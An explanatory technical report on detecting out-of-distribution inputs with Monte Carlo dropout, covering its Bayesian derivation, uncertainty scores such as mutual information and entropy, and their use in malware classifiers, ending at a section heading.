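# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with Monte Carlo dropout, and its use for malware detection

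## What the detector must do, and the terms needed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. For example, a classifier trained on images of cats and dogs might be given an image of an aeroplane. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is a detection method that requires fairly little computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a neural network to zero during training. MC dropout continues to do this after training, runs the same input through the network several times and treats disagreement among the runs as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tests the method on images, written language and malware (malicious software). The need for OOD detection is clearest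 for malware, because its writers keep changing it.

A malware classifier learns from past files labeled "benign" or "malicious", then gives every new file one of those two labels. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) studied Android detectors in which a network computes the probability that an app is malicious. The app is labeled "malicious" if that probability is 0.5 or above and "benign" if it is below. An app unlike anything in the training data is labeled in the same way, and the label doesn't show that the app is unfamiliar.

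An OOD detector adds a second number, a score for unfamiliarity. Files with a high score can go to a slower program or a human analyst, as Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) suggest for uncertain files in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*. They report that most antivirus vendors had for years been seeing at least 2 million new malicious files a month, and that on a typical network benign files outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. Production systems therefore limit false alarms to at most 0.1% of benign files, and preferably to 0.001% or fewer. Those limits apply to the verdict "malicious", but if the same analysts also handle "unfamiliar" alarms, those alarms must stay within much the same limits.

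### Four ways for a file to be unfamiliar

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. For malware, four cases are worth keeping apart:

- A new class. Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code or behaviour, and new families keep appearing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the term "semantic shift" for classes absent from training, where the model has no hope of reaching a correct label. A two-label malware classifier is slightly better off, since a new family is still malware and "malicious" is still the right answer. Nothing in training guarantees that the classifier will give it.
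- A new source. The files come from another country, app store or customer. Malware aimed at Brazilian banks may use techniques that are rare in a worldwide collection.
- Change over time. Benign and malicious software both move on while the classifier stays as it was. This overlaps with "concept drift", which strictly means a change in how labels depend on inputs. A change in the inputs alone is also a shift.
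- Deliberate modification. An attacker alters a malicious file so that it works as before but gets past the detector. Nothing forces such a file to look unusual, and the attacker has every reason to make it look ordinary.

Real test sets mix these. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested on Brazilian malware that differed from their training data in both source and date. They call the division between OOD and in-distribution inputs (those from the same distribution as the training data) a "false binary" because inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees.

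The detector also should not raise an alarm at every shift. A new release of a common word processor is a kind of shift, but its users want the classifier to keep calling it benign. Li and colleagues (2025) argue, for models in general, that when a shift is mild and leaves the correct label unchanged, a model that still classifies the input correctly is often more useful than one that flags it. Whoever builds a detector therefore has to decide which unfamiliar files an analyst should examine.

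### What the network computes

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the bytes of a file or a record of which system functions it calls, and passes it through layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The individual outputs of a layer are its units. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit $f_k$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

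$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the correct label gets a high probability on the training files. During training, dropout sets a random selection of units to zero on each forward pass (one run of an input through the network). At a dropout probability of 0.1, the value used in both Nguyen studies, about a tenth of the units are zero on any one pass. This discourages overfitting, which means learning quirks in the training files that do not recur elsewhere. Practitioners normally turn dropout off once training ends.

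A softmax probability only compares the classes with one another, so a probability of 99% doesn't show that the network was trained on similar files. If the logits are 2 for malicious and 0 for benign, the probability of malicious is 88%. If the gap triples to 6, the probability rises to 99.8%. Any input that produces a large enough gap gets a probability near 100%, whether or not the training data held anything similar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%.

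Training also does not reward the network for learning features that distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained to separate cars from trucks, which may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to share the features that the model uses to tell trucks from cars. A malware classifier can make the same mistake when a new malware family shares the few traits that the classifier uses to label a file benign.

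*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input, a ReLU network's top probability tends to 1 as the input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The proof needs a mild condition on the weights and, more importantly, inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, and so are the features of an Android detector that records each one as present or absent. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how a network will behave on such inputs, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the architecture.

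### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be uncertain for reasons that call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, if both IT departments and intruders install the same remote-control program, the same bytes appear in the training data under both labels, and more copies would not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data, as with the first file from a ransomware family with an unfamiliar structure. A few hundred correctly labeled examples would reduce it a great deal. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) gave this distinction its now usual form in deep learning and argued that only epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs from outside the training data, which is why OOD detectors try to measure it.

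Measuring it takes more than one set of weights. An ordinary network has a single value for each weight, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the values. The distribution starts as a prior, a guess made before seeing data, and Bayes' rule updates it:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $D$ for the training data. The posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, describes which weight settings remain plausible given the training files, with better-fitting settings counting for more. Most plausible settings agree on a familiar file, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar one because the training data never forced them to agree. Calculating the posterior requires $p(D)$, which involves adding up over every possible setting of the weights, and there is no exact way to do that for a deep network. Practitioners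 therefore use approximations such as MC dropout.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely solid. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink after all if one measures more about each input. For the remote-control program, a record of who installed it might resolve most cases. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also conflict. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) gives a case where only two models remain plausible and they completely contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain. MC dropout detectors use the disagreement definition.

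The assumption that epistemic uncertainty rises as inputs move away from the training data is a bigger problem for OOD detection. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) lists Kendall and Gal's statement of this assumption among the misleading implications of the standard view. In a thought experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), unlimited in-distribution data shrinks the posterior to a single parameter setting and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet unfamiliar inputs still exist. Whether epistemic uncertainty rises with distance from the training data should therefore be tested for each network, because it doesn't follow from the definition.

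### Correct, calibrated, or alert to unfamiliar files

Three goals are often confused in this literature, but achieving one does not guarantee the others. The classifier should label files correctly. It should also be calibrated, meaning that of the files it gives a 70% probability of being malicious, about 70% are. The OOD detector should flag files unlike the training data.

A classifier that outputs 0.51 for every malicious file and 0.49 for every benign one makes no errors but is very poorly calibrated. Conversely, if there are 80 benign files for every malicious one, a program that outputs 1/81 for every file is perfectly calibrated and right 98.8% of the time but detects no malware.

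Calibration can also improve without improving OOD detection. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the probabilities of modern networks did not match true frequencies. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant. With two classes, this changes the probabilities but not the order of the files by confidence, so a detector that relies on that ranking does no better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that calibration error rose under distribution shift in all the models it tested, both before and after temperature scaling.

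Whether an input is OOD is also separate from whether the classifier labels it correctly. A file from a new family is still OOD even if the classifier correctly calls it malicious, and the remote-control program can be entirely in-distribution even if the classifier mislabels it half the time.

### Measuring a detector

In this report, "OOD" is the positive answer. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of OOD files that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution files that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are OOD. Malware papers also use these terms with "malicious" as the positive answer, so a given figure may measure malware detection rather than OOD detection.

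Precision depends heavily on how rare OOD files are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 files come from unseen families and the detector flags 80 of the 100, a recall of 80%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 ordinary files, so precision is about 7% and roughly thirteen in fourteen alarms are false. Precision rises to 44% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and to 99% at 0.001%.

All three measures require a threshold, a score above which the detector raises the alarm. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require one. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it can be high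 even when recall is poor at the very low false-positive rates needed for malware detection.

An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score is reversed. At 0.2, ignoring ties, the OOD input has the lower score in 80% of pairs, and multiplying every score by −1 raises the AUC to 0.8. Often the cause is an implementation mistake, such as using a confidence score, which is high for familiar inputs, where an unfamiliarity score is needed. Sometimes the assumption behind the score is wrong. The builder must choose the score's direction before looking at the test data. A score that needs reversing for one kind of OOD input but not for another does not work as a general detector.

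### The baseline to beat

The simplest detector needs no dropout. Hendrycks and Gimpel take the largest softmax probability and treat a low value as a sign of an OOD input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The method can work even when a classifier is overconfident, because its top probability can still be lower, on average, for OOD inputs than for familiar ones. In their 2016 tests, a classifier of handwritten digits gave images of printed characters an average top probability of 92%, but the AUC was still 0.85. The AUC was 0.95 for a ten-class image classifier tested on photographs of scenes. It was only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text tested on blog posts, which are much closer to its training data.

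Nine years later, Li and colleagues (2025) still considered the baseline highly competitive. But when they set the threshold on 14 image models so that 95% of in-distribution images passed as familiar, on average more than 60% of OOD images also passed with the baseline and its close relatives. This is partly because ambiguous in-distribution images also get low probabilities. When the in-distribution images showed several objects each, the AUC against OOD images was only around 0.6.

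That is aleatoric uncertainty being mistaken for unfamiliarity, and a single softmax output is not enough to tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) cite a 2021 proof by Mukhoti and colleagues that epistemic uncertainty cannot be inferred from the softmax entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) of a network that gives the same output on every pass. The detector therefore needs more information, which MC dropout provides by making the passes differ.

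## Training a network with dropout and sampling from it

MC dropout drops different units on each pass. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses slightly different weights. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that these random weights can be used in place of draws from the posterior. The full derivation is in a separate appendix with the same title, Gal and Ghahramani (2015).

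### The approximate posterior

Let $M_i$ be the matrix of learned weights that multiplies the $K$ inputs of layer $i$. For each input, dropout draws a number $z$ that is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The weights in use on that pass are

$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_{i,1}, \ldots, z_{i,K})$$

Multiplying by the diagonal matrix keeps some columns of $M_i$ and sets the others to zero. Here $p_i$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so a dropout rate of 0.1 means $p_i = 0.9$.

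The resulting distribution over weights, $q(\theta)$, covers a huge number of weight settings, because a network with 1,000 droppable units has $2^{1000}$ possible masks (patterns of kept and dropped units). But it is still very restricted. Each weight can take only two values, its learned value and zero, and all the weights leading out of a unit become zero together. A true posterior could spread a weight over any range of values, with a wide spread for weights that the training data barely constrains. Training can adjust $q$ only by changing the learned values, since the builder fixes the dropout rate in advance.

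### Why ordinary training fits it

Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Its usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of $\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid D)$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)) = \log p(D) - \int q(\theta) \log p(D \mid \theta)\, d\theta + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta))$$

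The intractable quantity $p(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, so we can ignore it when minimising. Of the two remaining terms, the integral favours weights that fit the training labels, and the last term keeps $q$ close to the prior.

The integral splits into one term for each training example, and a single random mask gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of each term. For a classifier, the estimate is the negative log of the probability that the masked network assigns to the correct label. Dropout training computes this estimate because it draws a new mask for every example and applies the usual classification loss.

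The prior term has to be approximated. Gal and Ghahramani use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/l$ for each weight. But $q$ puts all its probability on isolated points, and the KL divergence between such a distribution and a normal one is infinite. They therefore replace each point with a normal distribution so narrow that a computer rounds the added noise to zero. For layers with many units, the divergence is then roughly a constant plus $p_i l^2/2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M_i$. The factor $p_i$ appears because a weight takes its learned value in only a fraction $p_i$ of draws.

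Dividing by the number of training examples $N$ gives the objective for a classifier:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\theta_n) + \sum_i \left( \frac{p_i l^2}{2N} \|M_i\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2N} \|m_i\|^2 \right)$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the set of masked weights drawn for example $n$, and $m_i$ holds the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its units' inputs. This is equivalent to ordinary dropout training with weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda_i$ times the squared weights, if $\lambda_i = p_i l^2 / 2N$.

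Because of this match, choosing the weight decay also sets the prior. With 100,000 training files, a keep probability of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001, $l^2$ is about 22 and the prior standard deviation is about 0.21. A builder who tuned the weight decay for accuracy set that prior unintentionally. With no weight decay, the match would need an infinitely wide prior, so the derivation no longer applies.

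In the direction used here, the KL divergence heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalises one that misses regions where the posterior has plenty. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) note that dropout networks, like most variational methods, therefore tend to fit one local peak of the posterior. Weight settings around other peaks may give different predictions for an unfamiliar file, but MC dropout never samples them. Some critics dispute whether the method is Bayesian, though this doesn't affect the sampling procedure.

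### The link to Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani state their result in terms of deep Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its covariance function determines how closely the values at two inputs are related. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into the next, much as a network stacks layers.

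Their claim is that a network of any depth, with dropout before every weight layer, is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. The hidden units come in through the covariance function

$$K(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\sigma(w^\top x + b)\,\sigma(w^\top x' + b)\, dw\, db$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's activation function, such as ReLU. Replacing the integral with an average over a finite number of random draws of $w$ and $b$ gives a layer with that many hidden units. Approximating the posterior over those weights with dropout masks then gives the objective above.

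A dropout network only approximates the uncertainty of an exact Gaussian process, because the derivation replaces the covariance function with an estimate from a finite sample and restricts the posterior to a very limited family. The link still suggests that the choice of activation function will affect the uncertainty, since each one corresponds to a different covariance function. Gal and Ghahramani saw this when they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict later values. The spread among passes kept growing with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs.

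### From passes to a prediction

Once the network is trained, the exact Bayesian prediction would average over the posterior. MC dropout averages over $T$ draws from $q$ instead:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \theta_t)$$

A classifier's prediction must be the average of the probabilities from each pass, not of the logits. Suppose the logit for "malicious" is 6 above the logit for "benign" on one pass and 2 below it on another. The probabilities of "malicious" are then 99.8% and 11.9%, which average to 56%. Averaging the logits first would give a gap of 2 and a probability of 88%, which hides most of the disagreement between the passes.

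The procedure has five steps:

1. Put dropout before the chosen layers and fix the dropout rate and the weight decay.
2. Train in the usual way, with a new mask for every example on every forward pass.
3. After training, leave dropout switched on. Software libraries usually switch it off together with other training-only behaviour, so the builder has to turn dropout alone back on.
4. Run the input through the network $T$ times with independent masks, and store the class probabilities from each pass. A detector that also uses the hidden layers must store their activations.
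5. Average the probabilities to classify the input, and compute an unfamiliarity score from the differences among the passes.

Steps 1 and 2 may already be done. Gal and Ghahramani point out that sampling doesn't change the network, so it works on an existing network that was trained with dropout.

To show what the samples look like, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran each through a digit classifier 100 times. The classifier labeled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For images near a change of label, the ranges of the competing digits' logits across the passes overlapped, and the probability of a single digit could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A single pass might still have given the label 5 with high confidence. They suggest asking a person to label such an image.

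They also compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. MC dropout had the best average log-likelihood, which rewards accurate predictions with realistic error margins, on all ten. But the test data came from random splits of the same datasets, so the experiment measures uncertainty only on inputs similar to the training data. Even on such inputs, later results are less favourable. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite a 2023 study by Khurjekar and Gerstoft on estimating the direction from which a signal arrives, in which the intervals from MC dropout contained the true value less often than required.

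### Which layers get dropout

The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer. A layer without dropout uses the same weights on every pass, which amounts to a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable setting of those weights. Gal and Ghahramani describe a network with dropout in only some layers as a mixture of MAP and Bayesian estimates. They advise using dropout throughout, but acknowledge that practitioners usually don't, because ordinary dropout after convolutional layers (which apply one small filter across the whole input) had reduced performance in some networks. Their own digit classifier had dropout only before its last fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

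Nguyen and colleagues (2022) put dropout before every layer of their image classifier (LeNet5) and their language classifier (Char-CNN). For malware they used MalConv, which reads the raw bytes of a file through convolutional layers. They put dropout only before its fully connected layers, so the weights of its convolutional layers are point estimates.

The position of the first dropout layer limits what the method can detect, because the layers before it give identical activations for a file on every pass. If those layers turn a new kind of malware into nearly the same activations as a familiar benign program, the later layers will treat the two files alike, however many passes the detector runs. Adding dropout to the early layers lets their activations vary between passes, although it may reduce accuracy. It is worth comparing the network with and without early dropout on validation data,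 especially when the existing network has dropout only at the end.

### The dropout rate

Published dropout rates vary widely. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 for the digit classifier and 0.1 or 0.2 for the carbon dioxide data. For small regression networks with 50 hidden units, they used 0.05 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, about 78% of passes drop none of the hidden units, so most passes hardly differ and a small sample may contain very little disagreement.

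In the few comparisons available, the dropout rate mattered less than this variety suggests. The tanh networks that Gal and Ghahramani trained at 0.1 and 0.2 differed in uncertainty early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on synthetic data with two input features. The rate made little difference except in the smallest networks, which had a single hidden layer of 20 units and lost accuracy at higher rates. Neither result is strong evidence about malware classifiers, which have far more inputs.

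One likely reason for the small effect is that training adapts the weights to the dropout rate. Training at 0.1 and then sampling at 0.5 produces more disagreement between predictions, but they come from a distribution that the training never fitted. A fair comparison of rates requires training a separate network for each.

### The number of passes and the cost

The average over $T$ passes has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation among single passes. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so $s$ is at most 0.5. The table gives the settings of four classifier studies, including the Android study by Li, Qiu and colleagues, and the largest possible standard error for each study's number of passes.

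| Study | Year | Data | Dropout rate | Passes | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gal and Ghahramani | 2016 | Rotated digit | 0.5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Li, Qiu and colleagues | 2021 | Android apps | 0.4 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2022 | Images, text, Windows programs | 0.1 | 32 | 0.09 |
| Grefsrud and colleagues | 2025 | Synthetic, two features | 0.3 | 200 | 0.04 |

Most files will have a much smaller error, because their passes differ less. Grefsrud and colleagues found no significant change in their results when they used 50 or 500 passes instead of 200. That suggests 50 may be enough for results like theirs, which are mostly averages over whole test sets. But an alarm depends on the score of a single file, where the noise isn't averaged out across files. If the score is close to the threshold, the file may raise an alarm on one run and not on the next. Using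 the same set of masks for every file makes the scores repeatable, but each score still has the sampling error that comes from using a small number of masks.

More passes reduce only the sampling error. As $T$ grows, the average converges to the prediction under $q$, so more passes can't correct a poor approximation to the posterior.

Running $T$ passes takes roughly $T$ times as much computation as running an ordinary classifier. At 32 passes, scanning 100,000 files takes as much computation as scanning 3.2 million files once. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run at the same time, which keeps the waiting time the same if the hardware has spare capacity, but the total computation is unchanged. Using dropout only in the last layers takes much less computation, since the detector can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest. A network like MalConv would then read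 the bytes of each file once instead of 32 times.

Training can also take longer. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani trained the dropout networks for ten times as many rounds as a competing method because dropout converges slowly, and a further tenfold increase improved the results considerably.

### The variance of a single unit

A single linear unit is enough to show where the disagreement comes from. With dropout on its inputs, the unit's output is $a = \sum_i w_i z_i x_i$, where each $z_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Each $z_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The draws are independent, so the variances add up:

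$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = p(1-p) \sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

With weights $w = (1, -2)$, inputs $x = (3, 1)$ and $p = 0.9$, the products $w_i x_i$ are 3 and −2. Their squares add up to 13, so the variance is $0.09 \times 13 = 1.17$. Listing the possible outputs gives the same answer. The output is 1 if dropout keeps both inputs (probability 0.81), 3 if it keeps only the first (0.09), −2 if it keeps only the second (0.09) and 0 if it keeps neither (0.01). If the inputs double to $(6, 2)$, the variance quadruples to 4.68.

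Most software also divides the surviving inputs by $p$, a step the formula leaves out. This keeps the average output the same with and without dropout and changes the factor $p(1-p)$ to $(1-p)/p$. The two variances become 1.44 and 5.78, so the larger is still four times the smaller.

The formula contains the dropout rate, the weights and the input, but no measure of how far the input lies from the training data. The training data affects the variance only through the weights. With the same weights and no rescaling, an input of $(0.3, 0.1)$ has a variance of 0.0117 whether the training set held thousands of similar inputs or none.

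A new feature can even leave the variance almost unchanged. Suppose an Android detector has an input for a permission that no app in the training data requested. That input was always 0, so its weights never affected the fit, and with enough training, weight decay shrinks them towards zero. When a new app requests the permission, $(w_i x_i)^2$ is close to zero, so the permission adds almost no variance between passes. Under an exact posterior, each of these weights would keep the full spread of its prior, because the training data doesn't constrain them. With the prior standard deviation of 0.21 from the earlier example, the permission would then add about 0.045 to the variance of every unit that it feeds.

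A deep network has many units and nonlinear layers, so an unusual combination of familiar features may still make the sampled predictions disagree. But the formula suggests another explanation for the spread in the carbon dioxide experiment. The later dates were both further from the training data and larger as input values, and larger inputs alone increase the spread in a ReLU network, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

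Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that the uncertainty can grow with the magnitude of the data and that its scale differs between datasets. For regression, they propose comparing each new input's uncertainty with the uncertainties on the training set. A standard deviation of 5 is extreme if nearly all the training values lie between 0.2 and 2, but low if most lie between 10 and 15. The comparison puts the scores of different models on a common scale, but it doesn't change the order of the inputs within one model, so an unfamiliar file with small activations can still get a lower uncertainty score than a familiar file with large ones.

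## Computing uncertainty from the sampled predictions

After $T$ passes over a file, a detector has $T$ sets of class probabilities and must reduce them to a single score. Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $k$, and $\bar p_k$ its average over all passes. Some scores measure how uncertain the averaged prediction is, and others measure how much the passes differ.

### The standard scores

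Most of them start from entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For two classes the maximum is 0.693.

Predictive entropy, $H(\bar p)$, is the entropy of the averaged prediction and measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the single passes, and practitioners use it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

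$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

This is the Monte Carlo estimate from $T$ dropout samples. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes mutual information as the amount we would learn about the weights from being told the input's true label. If all the plausible weight settings agree, we would learn little from the label. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls this split standard for OOD detection.

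Two other scores are simpler. One is the standard deviation over passes of a single class's probability, where $p_t$ is the probability of "malicious" on pass $t$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - \bar p)^2}$$

The other is the maximum averaged softmax, $\max_k \bar p_k$, which applies the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel to the average of the passes. It is high for familiar inputs, so it has to be reversed to measure uncertainty, for example by subtracting it from 1.

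Nguyen and colleagues (2022) use predictive entropy, mutual information and maximum averaged softmax as their baseline. For a two-class malware classifier, predictive entropy and maximum averaged softmax always rank files in the same order of uncertainty, because both depend only on how far $\bar p$ is from 0.5. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the averages (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

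### Why mutual information measures disagreement

Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence of each pass from the mean prediction. Writing out that average gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_k p_{t,k} \log \frac{p_{t,k}}{\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_k p_{t,k} \log p_{t,k} - \sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

The last term contains $\bar p_k$ twice because averaging $p_{t,k}$ over the passes gives $\bar p_k$. The first term on the right is the negative of the expected entropy, and the second, including its minus sign, is the predictive entropy, so the right-hand side is $I$.

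A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so mutual information is zero exactly when every pass gives the same probabilities. The 2021 Android study by Li and colleagues includes a "KL divergence" score alongside entropy and standard deviation, and this score equals mutual information when the passes are equally weighted.

### Three files and four passes

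Suppose a malware classifier runs four times on each of three files. It gives File A a 0.5 probability of being malicious on every run. File B gets 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and File C gets 0.99 on every run.

| Score | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.520 | 0 |
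| Maximum averaged softmax | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Files A and B have the same average prediction, so their predictive entropy and maximum softmax are also the same. File A could be the ambiguous remote-control program from the earlier example, with every sampled network giving it even odds. For File B, the sampled networks make confident but conflicting predictions, which is what we would hope to see for an unfamiliar file. Mutual information and standard deviation are high only for File B.

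### When every pass agrees

File C might be a common piece of malware with thousands of near-copies in the training data, or it might come from a new family that shares the few features the classifier relies on. The four passes give 0.99 in both cases, so no formula or threshold applied to those outputs can distinguish them. If the new family instead shares those features with benign software, all the passes might give 0.01, and the malware would get neither a "malicious" label nor an "unfamiliar" alarm.

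Expected entropy can't be negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. As Smith and Gal point out, mutual information is therefore always low when the average prediction is confident.

They also found such inputs in practice. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to represent each image of a handwritten digit by two numbers. They then generated images from points throughout this two-dimensional space and classified each one with a dropout network. The uncertainty estimates were reasonable near the training data, but further away there were "holes" where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense, including one it labelled a 2. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights filled in some of the holes. To catch the remaining cases, a detector needs information that the output probabilities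 don't contain, such as the activations of the hidden layers.

### When the choice of score matters

Li and colleagues (2021) compared predictive entropy, KL divergence and standard deviation on 2,000 randomly chosen Android apps from a different source than the training data. The three were closely related, so they used only entropy to measure uncertainty. They plot results for one detector with two alternatives to MC dropout (an ensemble of separately trained networks and a Bayesian network with normally distributed weights) and report similar results for their other models. They didn't test which of the three scores best separates unfamiliar apps from familiar ones.

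The softmax function is one likely reason the measures are so closely related. Suppose the logit for "malicious" is 1 below the logit for "benign" on one pass and 1 above it on another. The probabilities of "malicious" are then 27% and 73%, the predictive entropy is 0.693 and the mutual information is 0.111. If the "malicious" logit is instead 5 above on one pass and 7 above on the other, the gaps still differ by 2, but the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.9%. Predictive entropy falls to 0.025, and mutual information falls by a factor of about 90, to 0.0012. Files near the boundary between the labels therefore tend to score high on every measure, while softmax shrinks much of the disagreement about files that the classifier labels confidently.

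Standard deviation and mutual information are especially similar measures. Smith and Gal show that the first term in a series expansion of mutual information is proportional to the variance of the probabilities, which may explain why variance had worked fairly well in earlier studies despite having little theory behind it. But the two measures can rank files differently. In the two-class case, when the passes differ only a little, mutual information is roughly $\sigma^2 / (2\bar p(1-\bar p))$, where $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The same spread therefore gives higher mutual information when the mean $\bar p$ is near 0 or 1. For example, passes of 0.45 and 0.55 have the same standard deviation as passes of 0.89 and 0.99, but the first pair has a mutual information of 0.005 and the second 0.026.

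Entropy and mutual information differ most when many familiar inputs are ambiguous, like File A. Smith and Gal tested this by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Blending the autoencoder's compressed versions gives a realistic but ambiguous digit, while blending the pixels gives an overlay unlike any training image. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information stayed roughly constant across the realistic blends but peaked clearly for the overlays.

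They then tested a classifier of cats and dogs on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. The classifier had dropout only in its retrained final layers and used 20 passes. For one attack, the AUC was 0.73 with mutual information but only 0.07 with predictive entropy. The attack produces confident wrong answers, so the altered images had lower entropy than many ordinary photographs. Reversing the entropy score would have raised its AUC to 0.93, but it would then miss unfamiliar inputs that produce high entropy. Against the weakest attack, mutual information had an AUC of only 0.56.

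In other tests, different scores worked best. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) found that only entropy worked reliably across all its networks, and that it clearly beat variance and mutual information. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty worked best against one attack on images, and measures of epistemic uncertainty against another. These inputs were all adversarial, so the results are weak evidence about files that are unfamiliar for ordinary reasons, but they suggest that no single score is best everywhere. Every score uses the same stored passes, so a builder can compare them all on validation data with almost no extra computation.

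### Does mutual information isolate epistemic uncertainty?

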